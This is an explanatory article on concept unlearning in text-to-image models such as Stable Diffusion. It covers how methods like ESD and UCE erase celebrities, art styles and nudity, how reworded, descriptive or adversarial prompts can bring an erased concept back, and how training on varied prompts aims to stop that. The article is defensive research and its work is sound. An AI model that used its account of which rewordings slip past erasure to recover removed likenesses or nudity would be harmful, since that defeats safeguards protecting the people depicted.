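# Training with varied prompts to make concept unlearning hold up against rewording

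## What does it mean to make a model unlearn a concept?

Concept unlearning, also called concept erasure, changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept may be a person, a cartoon character, a painter's style, a kind of object, or something broad like nudity. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate pictures from written prompts and were trained on billions of images collected from the web. Those images include pictures of actors who never agreed to their use, work by artists who object to imitation (several have sued), and a good deal of pornography.

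Instead of unlearning a concept, developers can filter the training images and train again, but this takes a lot of computation and may not remove the concept completely. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that preparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way took 150,000 GPU-hours, and a nudity detector still flagged 417 of the images they generated from 4,703 test prompts. Developers can also screen the finished images with a classifier. Unlike unlearning, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with the code and weights can bypass the screening by deleting the classifier.

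Concept unlearning also differs from older work on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples. Nobody knows which of several billion images Stable Diffusion learned the actor Henry Cavill's appearance from, so the developer has to specify the concept another way. This is usually done with a keyword prompt, either the name alone or the name in a fixed phrase such as "a photo of Henry Cavill". Keyword prompts are convenient, but after unlearning, a differently worded request can sometimes still produce images of the actor. Training with varied prompts is an attempt to fix that.

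### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a network that removes noise, and a decoder that produces the final image.

The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The list of vectors is the prompt's embedding, written $\tau(c)$ for a prompt $c$. The list always has 77 vectors, so the encoder truncates longer prompts and pads shorter ones. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that the image network uses the whole list rather than one summary vector.

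The encoder computes each vector from its own token and all the tokens before it, so later vectors accumulate the meaning of earlier ones. *STEDiff* (2026) found that a single end-of-text vector, one of those that fill the unused places, was enough to produce an image similar to the one from the full set. So in "a photo of Henry Cavill", the vectors after the two or so for his name also contain information about the actor.

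The picture itself starts as noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design that Stable Diffusion uses. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, because working on the latent costs far less than working on pixels. Training takes the latent $z_0$ of a captioned image and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

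$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step number, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so a high step number means a noisier latent. A network with weights $\theta$, usually of a type called a U-Net, then predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's embedding. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction:

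$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\big\|_2^2$$

To generate a picture, the sampler reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it until a clean latent remains for the decoder. The layout forms in the early steps, before the detail. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to decide which steps to fine-tune.

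Samplers normally add a trick called classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(\varnothing))+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(\varnothing))\big],\qquad w>1$$

The term in brackets is the part of the prediction due to the prompt. If the prompt is "Henry Cavill", this term is the direction the sampler has to move in to produce a picture of Henry Cavill rather than an arbitrary picture.

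The text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(c),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(c)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the U-Net's current features of the image, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ matrices are learned weights. Every patch of the image supplies a query $Q$, and every token supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. The softmax turns the match between a patch's query and the tokens' keys into weights that add up to one, and the patch receives the values mixed in those proportions. Only $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on the text, so a developer who edits those two matrices changes what the words do to the picture and can leave everything else alone.

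### Moving the noise prediction

Unlearning methods can therefore target either the network's output or its cross-attention weights. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) accordingly divide the methods into output-based and attention-based ones.

Output-based methods keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta$, and fine-tune a second copy, with weights $\theta'$. Let $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ be short for the noise that the model with weights $\theta$ predicts on reading the prompt $c$, where both copies see the same noisy latent at the same step. In the general form that Pham and colleagues give, training then minimises

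$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\big\|_2^2+\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_p)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_p)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The prompt $c_e$ names the concept to erase, here "Henry Cavill", and $c_a$ names the anchor concept, a harmless stand-in such as "a man". The first term trains the new model to predict, given "Henry Cavill", the noise that the old model predicted given "a man". If this succeeds, a request for the actor produces an anonymous man. The prompt $c_p$ names something worth keeping, such as another actor, and the second term, called the preservation term, penalises any change in the prediction for it. Some methods omit this term. Averaging over the target prompts, the prompts to keep, the steps and the noisy latents makes these methods slow, and they typically need thousands of training iterations.

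The method that later work most often starts from, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, fits this formula only loosely, because it has no anchor. Gandikota and colleagues wanted to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. In symbols, they wanted a new distribution proportional to $P_\theta(x)/P_\theta(c_e\mid x)^{\eta}$, where $x$ is an image and $\eta$ sets the strength. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

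$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,\tau(c_e))\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(\varnothing))-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c_e))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(\varnothing))\big]$$

The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance but has a minus sign, which is why the method is called negative guidance. Ordinary guidance moves the sample toward Henry Cavill, while ESD trains the model so that his name moves the sample away from him. With $\eta=0$, the training target would be the empty-prompt prediction, the same as using the empty prompt as an anchor. Any positive $\eta$ moves the target past that prediction, further away from Cavill. The procedure needs no training images. At each of 1,000 updates, the model being edited generates a partly denoised latent from his name, the frozen copy makes its two predictions on that latent, and the edited model is trained to match their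 combination.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the wording of the prompt, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing named artists. ESD-u tunes the other layers and suppresses the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, which is useful for removing nudity. In their test on artists, 13 participants looked at a set of real works by one artist and rated from 1 to 5 how likely another image was to be by the same artist. Imitations from unedited Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12.

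Whole objects were harder to erase cleanly. They used ESD-u to erase ten object classes one at a time, then ran an image classifier on images generated from the prompt "an image of a [class name]". On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, to 63.2%. The classifier still recognized churches more than half the time after that class was erased, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building.

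Raising $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but does more damage to unrelated ones. For nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. ESD's loss has no preservation term to limit this damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later added one in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Their term is computed over a set of ordinary prompts and multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses.

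### Editing the cross-attention weights

Attention-based methods skip the noise prediction altogether. In their standard form they look for new matrices $W'$ that minimise

$$\sum_{c_e\in E}\big\|W'\tau(c_e)-W\tau(c_a)\big\|_2^2+\sum_{c_p\in P}\big\|W'\tau(c_p)-W\tau(c_p)\big\|_2^2$$

$W$ is the original $W_K$ or $W_V$, and the method solves the problem for each. $E$ is the set of concepts to erase, each with its own anchor $c_a$, and $P$ is the set to keep. The first sum makes the new matrix map the embedding of "Henry Cavill" to the key or value that $W$ produced for "a man". The second sum is again a preservation term.

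No image appears anywhere in this loss, and no diffusion step either. It is a least-squares problem, the kind that a statistician solves to fit a line, and it has an exact answer. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, derived it for their method UCE, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2024:

$$W'=\Big(\sum_{E}W\tau(c_a)\tau(c_e)^{\top}+\sum_{P}W\tau(c_p)\tau(c_p)^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}\tau(c_e)\tau(c_e)^{\top}+\sum_{P}\tau(c_p)\tau(c_p)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

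A UCE edit takes less than a minute. When a name has several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor, so "Cavill" takes on the keys and values of "man". The anchor for a painter is a word like "art", and the anchor for nudity is the empty prompt.

The preservation term matters because a single matrix handles every prompt, so a change made for one embedding also shifts the results for nearby embeddings. An earlier closed-form method, TIME, guarded against this by penalising any change to the matrix equally in all directions. UCE instead lets the developer list what to protect. Gandikota and colleagues tested this with 1,000 artists, erasing some and listing the rest for preservation. Image quality on everyday captions stayed close to the original model's with 100 artists erased but had collapsed by 500. On the same ten object classes as before, UCE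 reduced recognition of the erased class to 2.6% and left recognition of the others at 79.8%. Both figures are better than ESD-u's, though they come from UCE's own developers.

UCE is fast, but Pham and colleagues note that attention-based methods can be less stable, since the loss doesn't measure whether the new keys and values still lead to a sensible picture. Both UCE and ESD remain in use. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE as a baseline because it applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections and needs no retraining. ESD's loss was written for models that predict noise, but *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for Flux, a newer image model that instead predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the latent).

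### Unlearning in a language model

Developers use examples of text to specify what a language model should unlearn, because it has no noise prediction to redirect. The forget set holds the material to remove, such as questions and answers about one author or passages from one book. The retain set holds material on which the model's behaviour must stay the same. A common method lowers the probability of the forget-set answers or trains the model to refuse instead, while a second loss term keeps the retain-set answers unchanged. This second term plays the same role as the preservation term in an image model. The forget set corresponds to the keyword prompt and has the same weakness if it contains each fact in only one wording.

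### How researchers score the result

An unlearning method has to remove the target concept while preserving the model's ability to generate everything else. A model that outputs only grey squares has removed the target, but it has lost everything else too. Some measures are used to test both removal and preservation, and a higher score on these is better for one test and worse for the other.

| Measure | What it is | Better on the target | Better on what should stay |
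|---|---|---|---|
| ESR-k (erasure success rate) | Share of prompts for an erased object where the object is missing from an image classifier's top k guesses | Higher | – |
| PSR-k (preservation success rate) | Share of prompts for a kept object where the right object is among the top k guesses | – | Higher |
| GPT-score | Resemblance to a reference picture, which a vision-language model grades from 0 to 4, given as a percentage | Lower | Higher |
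| NudeNet count | Number of exposed body parts, or of images showing them, that the detector NudeNet finds in a fixed batch | Lower | – |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attack prompts that bring the erased concept back | Lower | – |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between the statistics of generated images and those of a reference set, usually real photographs | – | Lower |
| CLIP score, or CLIP-t | Agreement between an image and its prompt, according to CLIP | – | Higher |
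| CLIP-i | Similarity between the edited model's images and the original's, according to CLIP | Lower | Higher |
| LPIPS | Perceptual difference between two images | – | Lower |

Several of these numbers are easy to misread because ESR depends on how well the classifier recognised the object before erasure. In Pham and colleagues' results, unedited Stable Diffusion already has an ESR-1 of 0.880 for "cassette player", which looks like successful erasure. Its ESR-5 is 0.068, meaning that the classifier nearly always had the right answer in its top five, so only ESR-5 is very informative for this object.

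Despite its name, Pham and colleagues computed the GPT-score with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from Alibaba. Its grades run from 0, where nobody in the picture resembles the reference person, to 4, where the person is unmistakably there. A grade of 1 means "almost certainly not the same person", yet it converts to 25%. An average of 25% therefore doesn't show whether the model can still produce the face of an actor who wants it removed. That average could come from a hundred pictures of vaguely similar strangers, or from twenty-five unmistakable likenesses and seventy-five pictures that look nothing like him.

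NudeNet counts usually come from the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, and they are hard to compare across papers. Gandikota and colleagues reported a drop from 796 to 134 with ESD-u, while Pham and colleagues, using the same prompts, counted 743 for the original model and 377 for ESD. Comparisons within one paper are safer. An attack success rate likewise means little without the name of the attack, because a stronger search for prompts will produce a higher rate on the same model.

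Researchers usually compute FID and CLIP score using captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. These scores can show that a model still draws kitchens and dogs, but they are much less likely to show that it has lost a particular actor who resembles the target, because hardly any COCO caption would call for him. A small improvement in FID can also mislead. After erasing nudity, ESD-u scored 13.68, against 14.50 for the original model, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest this may be because COCO itself lacks nudity. Papers also report CLIP scores on different scales, with the original model scoring 0.159 on COCO captions in the ESD paper and 31.3 in the UCE paper.

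## Why can a reworded prompt bring an erased concept back?

Someone can request a picture of Henry Cavill without typing the keyword prompt that the developer used for unlearning. To test whether the concept is gone, researchers change the prompt in one of four ways: they add context to the name, describe the target without naming it, search for a prompt that defeats the unlearning, or add noise to the embedding.

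### Four kinds of change

A contextual variant keeps the target's name and adds an action, a scene or another subject, as in "A photo of Henry Cavill walking with a man." *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of 206 concepts from bicycles to brand logos, makes simple variants by attaching an adjective, a verb or some other prefix to the name. It classes both these variants and the bare name as "explicit" prompts.

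A prompt can describe a concept without naming it. Wei and colleagues use a prompt for "dog" that begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and Pham and colleagues describe a banana as "a yellow fruit that monkeys love". ChatGPT wrote the descriptions in EMMA, along with a list of synonyms and nicknames for each concept, and human raters checked that the indirect prompts made sense. Most of the five unlearning methods in the benchmark did noticeably worse on these prompts than on explicit ones.

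It isn't always obvious that a model should refuse such a description. The one for Vincent van Gogh mentions sunflowers, cypress trees and thick brushwork. A developer who has erased Van Gogh's style presumably still wants the model to draw sunflowers, and it's hard to say how thick the brushwork can be before it counts as his style. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) uses a language model to write prompts that relate to the erased concept without naming it, then compares the erased model's pictures with the original model's. If the erasure worked, the only difference should be the missing style.

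An adversarial prompt is text that somebody found by searching or optimising for prompts that bring the erased concept back. It doesn't have to read like something a person would write. Tests with adversarial prompts measure what a determined attacker can achieve, whereas ordinary users might type contextual variants and descriptions without trying to get around the erasure.

To add noise to an embedding, a researcher runs a normal prompt through the text encoder and adds random numbers to the resulting vectors before they enter the image network. The prompt's wording doesn't change. Anyone with the model's weights can do this, but a website's prompt box doesn't allow it. Researchers mainly use it to find out how far an embedding can move before the concept disappears from the pictures.

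### One training prompt, many routes

The usual explanation for why erased concepts return is that keyword unlearning trains the model at a single point in the text-embedding space. Pham and colleagues call the keyword a "narrow point estimate" of the concept. In an output-based method, the loss averages over many denoising steps and noisy latents, but if the only target prompt is "a photo of Henry Cavill", the text embedding is the same every time. Any weights that produce the anonymous man for that embedding bring the erasure term to zero, even if they still produce Cavill for "Henry Cavill jogging across a bridge" or for a description of his best-known role. Whether he still appears for those prompts depends on how far the change happens to spread.

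As Pham and colleagues point out, the captions in web-scale collections such as LAION-5B describe things in many ways and many contexts. The original model learned to connect many wordings with the actor's face. The developer has disconnected only one of them, so the others can still produce it.

The text encoder's design suggests why some rewordings change the trained prompt's vectors more than others. A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so adding "waving" to the end of "a photo of Henry Cavill" changes only the vectors after the name. Adding a word before the name, as in "a photo of a smiling Henry Cavill", changes the name's vectors too. A description that doesn't name him has no vector for "Cavill". UCE specifically redirects that vector, so its edit can affect the description only to the extent that the description's vectors resemble it. The edit also leaves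 most of the image network unchanged, including whatever weights draw the face.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) similarly argues that erasure stays tied to the prompts the developer used, and that a prompt with a similar meaning but different words can reactivate the concept. It makes the same argument about methods that edit the attention layers. According to *VisualErase* (2026), researchers have largely responded by supplying more text. Early methods weakened the model's response to a target prompt, and some later ones edit additional text associations or train against adversarial prompts.

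### Does the concept really cover a region?

Pham and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "a photo of Cassette Player" and the same phrase with "Church". They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often the right object was among an image classifier's top five predictions. For churches, the rate fell from 100% without noise to 91% at a noise ratio of 0.3, 54% at 0.5 and 2% at 1.0. For cassette players, it fell from 97% to 74%, 37% and 0% at the same noise levels. The prompt "nudity" showed a similar decline, from 100 unsafe images without noise to 91 at a ratio of 0.3 and 48 at 0.5.

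These results show that many embeddings besides the exact one for "church" produce a church. But the experiment used the original model, with nothing erased, so it doesn't show that keyword unlearning leaves the surrounding embeddings unaffected. If the network treats neighbouring embeddings alike, changing its response to the embedding for "church" should also change its response to the closest neighbours. Measuring how far this effect spreads would require repeating the experiment on a model after unlearning. Random noise is also a poor guide to paraphrases, because a paraphrase moves the embedding in a particular direction and possibly a long way.

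Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tested actual rewording after removing a concept. Their method, SAEParate, trains a sparse autoencoder and leaves the image model's weights unchanged. The autoencoder is an additional network that represents the image model's internal activity with a few active features out of many (64 out of 20,480 in this test). SAEParate suppresses the features associated with the target concept while the model generates a picture.

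The concepts to be erased were combinations of an object and a style, such as dogs in cartoon style. The model was supposed to keep drawing dogs in other styles and other things as cartoons. The standard test prompt had the form "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style". For the comparison, Kim and colleagues paraphrased this template, replaced the object's name with synonyms and described the style in more natural language.

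| Measure | Standard prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Target combination removed | 86.2% | 81.3% |
| Same style kept for other objects | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Same object kept in other styles | 91.4% | 91.3% |

Rewording raised the failure rate from 13.8% to 18.7%, an increase of about a third, and had almost no effect on what the model was meant to keep. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEParate isn't tied to the exact template. That seems fair, but the autoencoder had probably already seen varied wording. The full training set has 80 different sentences per object, all ending with the same kind of style phrase, and the autoencoder in this test was trained on only an eighth of that set. No version was trained on a single sentence, so the test can't show how much the variety helped.

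The percentages also understate what SAEParate can do, since it removed 94.1% of targets on standard prompts when trained on the full training set. They combine all three kinds of rewording, and the comparison leaves out the original model. That model may have failed to produce the target from some of the reworded prompts, and those failures would count as successful removals.

Adversarial prompts can weaken erasure far more than this. In a separate test on erased objects, an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk cut SAEParate's removal rate from 94.9% to 49.7%. Another attack, Ring-A-Bell, only reduced it from 93.6% to 92.8%. A model that handles ordinary paraphrases may still be easy to attack, and resisting one attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist another.

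### A worked illustration

A small linear example can show how the gap arises and the trade-off in closing it. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each prompt has three coordinates, which represent the target's name, a description of the target, and the target's class, such as film actors.

- The prompt by name is $(1,0,1)$.
- The prompt by description is $(0,1,1)$.
- A prompt for another member of the class is $(0,0,1)$.

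Suppose unlearning adds a change $\Delta W$ to one of the cross-attention matrices, and erasing the actor means shifting the matrix's output by a fixed vector $v$. The smallest change that does this is $\Delta W = v\,k^{\top}$, where $k$ is the smallest vector with $k\cdot x=1$ for every trained prompt $x$. The output for any other prompt $y$ then shifts by $(k\cdot y)\,v$, which is the full shift when $k\cdot y=1$ and no shift when $k\cdot y=0$. We use the smallest $k$ because gradient descent on a linear least-squares loss also ends there if it starts from the original weights.

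With the name as the only trained prompt,

$$k=\frac{x}{x\cdot x}=\left(\tfrac12,\,0,\,\tfrac12\right)$$

This $k$ shifts both the description and the other actor by 0.5, because each shares only the class coordinate with the trained prompt. Both are therefore half erased, though erasing the other actor was unintended.

Now train on the name and the description together. The first two entries of $k$ must be equal, and each must add up to 1 with the class entry $c$. Minimising the squared length $2(1-c)^2+c^2$ gives $c=\tfrac23$, and hence

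$$k=\left(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,\tfrac23\right)$$

The description now gets the full shift of 1, but the other actor's shift rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A change in the class coordinate counts toward both trained prompts, so it is the most efficient place to put the change.

A preservation term can prevent this. In the example, holding the other actor at 0 forces the class entry of $k$ to be 0. If the name is the only prompt to erase, $k=(1,0,0)$ and the description doesn't shift. Adding the description as a second prompt to erase gives $k=(1,1,0)$.

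| Trained to erase | Other member held at 0? | Shift of name | Shift of description | Shift of other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Name and description | No | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Name | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on more wordings closes the gap, but it can increase collateral forgetting if those wordings share little besides the class. The preservation term lets the model distinguish the target's description from the other actor. Without the extra wordings, though, this term makes the description a better way to recover the target, because the description had been partly erased only through the class. A developer who protects other actors without adding wordings for the target could therefore end up with a model that looks more precise but is easier to get around.

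*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes a test that erases "cat" and synonyms such as "kitten" and "tabby", then checks whether the model can still draw tigers and cheetahs.

Contextual variants give a different result from descriptions. Suppose each scene has its own coordinate, and the developer trains on the name in 20 different scenes with no preservation term. The smallest $k$ then shifts the name in a new scene by 0.98, and both the description and the other actor by 0.49. Compared with training on the bare name, adding the scenes does essentially nothing more to erase the description and no extra harm to the other actor. Pham and colleagues make the stronger claim that a name in context correlates less with neighbouring concepts than the bare name does, so training on it should reduce collateral forgetting. The illustration shows only a very small benefit of that kind, but it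 fits their mixed results on prompts that describe the video-game character Mario without naming him.

### What the linear picture leaves out

Real embeddings don't have separate coordinates for the name, the description and the class. A text encoder trained on many captions about an actor may place his name near his famous roles, so training on the name alone could shift a description by more than in the illustration. But if a description of the target also fits a concept that the developer wants to keep, the two may have nearly the same embedding. A linear edit can then shift one fully and leave the other unchanged only by changing the weights a great deal, which is likely to disturb other prompts.

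The illustration also overstates how well preservation terms work. It gives the other actor no coordinate for his name, so holding him at 0 protects every film actor. If he has one, and the developer erases the target by name while holding him at 0, an actor who isn't on the preservation list still shifts by 0.33. Real preservation terms are penalties rather than exact constraints, so even the listed actors can change somewhat.

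After a shift of 0.5, the picture may still be an unmistakable likeness or may show a complete stranger, because the altered keys and values pass through a softmax, many layers and dozens of denoising steps. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses a linear projection in the attention layers, but cautions that this doesn't make the model's concepts linear overall. It suggests that prompts combining several concepts may need nonlinear methods.

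The illustration fails most clearly for contextual variants. When Pham and colleagues erased five objects with ESD, the objects came back more often from prompts that placed them in a scene. If a scene only added a coordinate, training on the name alone would give "Henry Cavill waving" the full shift of 1, and the variant should be no harder to erase than the name. But the encoder mixes the added words into the later vectors, and the image network responds to the mixture, so the effect of the name can't be separated from its context as neatly as in the three-coordinate illustration.

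## How are varied prompts built and used to train an image model?

An erased actor can reappear when a prompt places him in a scene, so one remedy is to unlearn him using prompts that place him in scenes. Pham and colleagues call their version Diversified Prompting. It replaces the single keyword prompt in an output-based method with a set of contextual variants, usually 20 for each target. The rest of the method can stay the same, so a developer can add varied prompts to ESD or one of its successors without building a new system.

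### What happens in one update

The developer starts with a list $S$ of contexts, such as "waving" or "shaking hands with a woman". At each update, the training program picks a context $s$ and attaches it to both the target's name and the anchor. With "waving", this gives "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" and "a photo of a man waving". As in other output-based methods, training makes the edited model's prediction for the first prompt match the original's prediction for the second. Averaged over contexts, the loss is

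$$\mathbb{E}_{s\in S}\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(s+c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(s+c_a)\big\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_p)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_p)\big\|_2^2$$

The plus sign in $s+c_e$ means joining the two texts before encoding, not adding their vectors. Contexts aren't added to the prompts to keep, $c_p$, and the second term appears only if the underlying method already had a preservation term. Each update needs only one pair of prompts, so a longer list of contexts doesn't make it slower.

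### Why the anchor gets the same context

The two prompts in a pair differ only in who is waving. To see why that helps, suppose the original model's prediction were the sum of a part $b$ for the empty prompt, a part $u$ for the context, and a part for the person, which is $v_e$ for Henry Cavill and $v_a$ for an ordinary man. Real predictions don't add up this neatly, but the sum is good enough to compare possible training targets. The model starts by predicting $b+u+v_e$ for "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", and training has to move that prediction by the amount in the right-hand column.

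| Training target | Required change |
|---|---|
| The original model's prediction for "a photo of a man waving" | $v_a-v_e$ |
| The original model's prediction for "a photo of a man" | $v_a-v_e-u$ |
| ESD's negative guidance, computed from "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" | $-(1+\eta)(v_e+u)$ |

When both prompts share the context, $u$ cancels and only the identity changes. If the anchor were just "a photo of a man", the model would also learn to leave out the waving. With 20 contexts, it would learn to ignore 20 actions, at least in prompts with this name, and the damage could spread to other people who wave. Negative guidance would be worse because it would push the model away from waving as strongly as from Cavill.

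It is unclear whether Diversified-ESD, which combines varied prompts with ESD, uses an anchor, since plain ESD has none. Pham and colleagues don't give a separate formula for it. They describe output-based methods in general, including ESD, as matching the target to an anchor, so their loss would train Diversified-ESD toward "a photo of a man waving", which would be sensible given the last row of the table. If so, Diversified-ESD differs from the ESD that Gandikota and colleagues published in both its prompts and its anchor, and a comparison between them would measure both changes at once. Running ESD with an anchor and a single keyword prompt would separate the two, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

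### Writing the contexts and filtering them

Pham and colleagues have ChatGPT write the contexts. They give it a rule for the kind of target and one example, aiming for prompts that show the concept as it would naturally appear rather than arbitrary variations.

| Target | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A simple action | "a photo of Henry Cavill smiling" |
| Character | A simple action | "A photo of Mario fighting" |
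| Object | The place or scene | "Image of a Cassette Player on the stage floor during band practice" |
| Artist's style | The subject of the picture | "a work of art of a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan" |
| Nudity | The kind of body or picture | "nudity man", "nudity portrait", "nudity torso" |

The original model then generates several images from each candidate prompt, using different random seeds, and a recognition model checks them for the target. A prompt stays in the set only if the recognition model detects the target consistently and with high confidence. The paper doesn't give the number of images or the cut-off.

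Filtering may be useful because prompts that don't produce the target contribute little to training. If the original model draws a stranger when someone asks for Henry Cavill in some unusual situation, its prediction is already close to the one for "a man" in that situation. The loss is therefore small before training starts, and the update changes almost nothing. However, the filter would presumably also remove a prompt that produces the actor one time in five, and a user who generated 20 pictures from that prompt would get about four likenesses.

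The recipe works most naturally for people and characters, because prompts can show them doing things like waving. Prompts for an object such as a cassette player have to describe a scene instead, which Pham and colleagues think takes emphasis away from the object. They give this as one reason varied prompts helped little when they erased objects one at a time. The other is that the keyword methods were already close to perfect at that task.

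Styles cause a different problem. One training prompt for Kelly McKernan's style describes a fox with a bushy tail, which McKernan never painted. Pham and colleagues suspect that such prompts may not evoke the style strongly enough to erase it well. The filter should have rejected any prompt that failed to produce the style, but perhaps it works less well here because a painter's style is harder to recognise than a face. The researchers could have written prompts closer to McKernan's work, but they wanted a recipe that works for any concept without special study.

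For nudity, the diversified versions differ from earlier methods in the layers they tune as well as in their prompts. Earlier methods, such as ESD-u, usually tune the layers outside cross-attention for this target, while the diversified versions tune the cross-attention layers. An improvement over a keyword method may therefore not come entirely from the wording of the prompts.

Word order may matter too, although the paper doesn't discuss it. In the prompts for people, the context comes after the name, so the vectors for "Henry" and "Cavill" are the same in all 20 prompts. A user who puts a word in front of the name produces name vectors that never occurred in training. In the style prompts, the subject comes before the painter's name, so the name gets different vectors each time. Moving the context in front of the name in some of the actors' prompts would be easy to try.

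All of these prompts are contextual variants that keep the target's name or keyword. Pham and colleagues mention "the first Black U.S. president" as a name-free way of asking for Barack Obama, but their rule for people wouldn't produce it. The loss would also work with such descriptions. For example, a developer could pair "the first Black U.S. president waving" with "a man waving" and train as before. Without such pairs, there is no strong reason to expect the unlearning to hold up against descriptions, since adding scenes did almost nothing to erase the description in the earlier linear illustration.

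### How much context is enough?

To find out how detailed the contexts should be, Pham and colleagues trained four versions of Diversified-ESD to erase Henry Cavill. Each version used 20 prompts from one level of complexity.

| Level | What the prompt adds to the name | Example of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple action | "gesturing" |
| 2 | An interaction with someone else | "walking with a man" |
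| 3 | An interaction and another element of the scene | "listening to a man beside a bookshelf" |
| 4 | A fuller, more natural scene | "jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man wearing a campaign T-shirt" |

They compared these with ESD trained on "A photo of Henry Cavill". The test prompts for erasure all name the actor and come in eight kinds: the bare name, the four levels above, close-ups of the face, half-body portraits and full-body shots. They measured preservation with 1,500 prompts for 15 other celebrities.

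Even the Level 1 prompts gave better erasure and preservation than the keyword. Results improved up to Level 3, which balanced the two best, but erasure got worse at Level 4.

Pham and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. A short prompt is mostly about the actor, so his identity strongly influences every denoising step. The Level 4 prompt also includes a bridge, dawn light, a second man and a T-shirt, which come to dominate the picture as denoising goes on. The actor's identity then makes up less of what the model learns to change.

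One possible cause is the size of the face. The loss adds up squared differences over the whole latent. The bridge should look much the same whether Henry Cavill or an ordinary man is jogging across it, so most of the difference comes from the man. If his face shrinks from half the width and height of the picture to an eighth, its area falls by a factor of 16, and its contribution to the loss falls by roughly as much. This dilution is a reasonable explanation, but the paper doesn't measure the identity signal during training.

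The test results could have other explanations. Five of the eight kinds of test prompt describe the actor alone, while the Level 4 version trained only on busy scenes, so most of its test prompts were unlike its training prompts. The description of this experiment also doesn't mention the filter. If it wasn't used, the original model may have failed to draw a recognisable Cavill from some of the Level 4 prompts, and the new model would have learned very little from those prompts.

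Levels 2 and 3 may also have succeeded for a reason other than their complexity. In the examples for those levels, a second man appears in both halves of the pair, as in "a photo of a man walking with a man" on the anchor side. The model is therefore trained to change one man while leaving the other alone, which could by itself improve preservation.

Treating Level 3 as a general rule would be risky, because the evidence comes from one actor and one method. Pham and colleagues used prompts like those of Level 1 in their main experiments on celebrities. The paper doesn't test a mixture of levels, so it gives no evidence that mixing them does harm. A developer might do best to combine several levels and keep the bare name in the set, because when Pham and colleagues erased five objects together, Diversified-ESD did worse than plain ESD on the short prompts that plain ESD had trained on.

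The number of prompts mattered less than their content. To test the effect of number, Pham and colleagues kept the prompts at Level 1 and again erased Henry Cavill.

| Training prompts | GPT-score for Cavill (lower is better) | GPT-score for other celebrities (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword only (plain ESD) | 8.20 | 82.37 |
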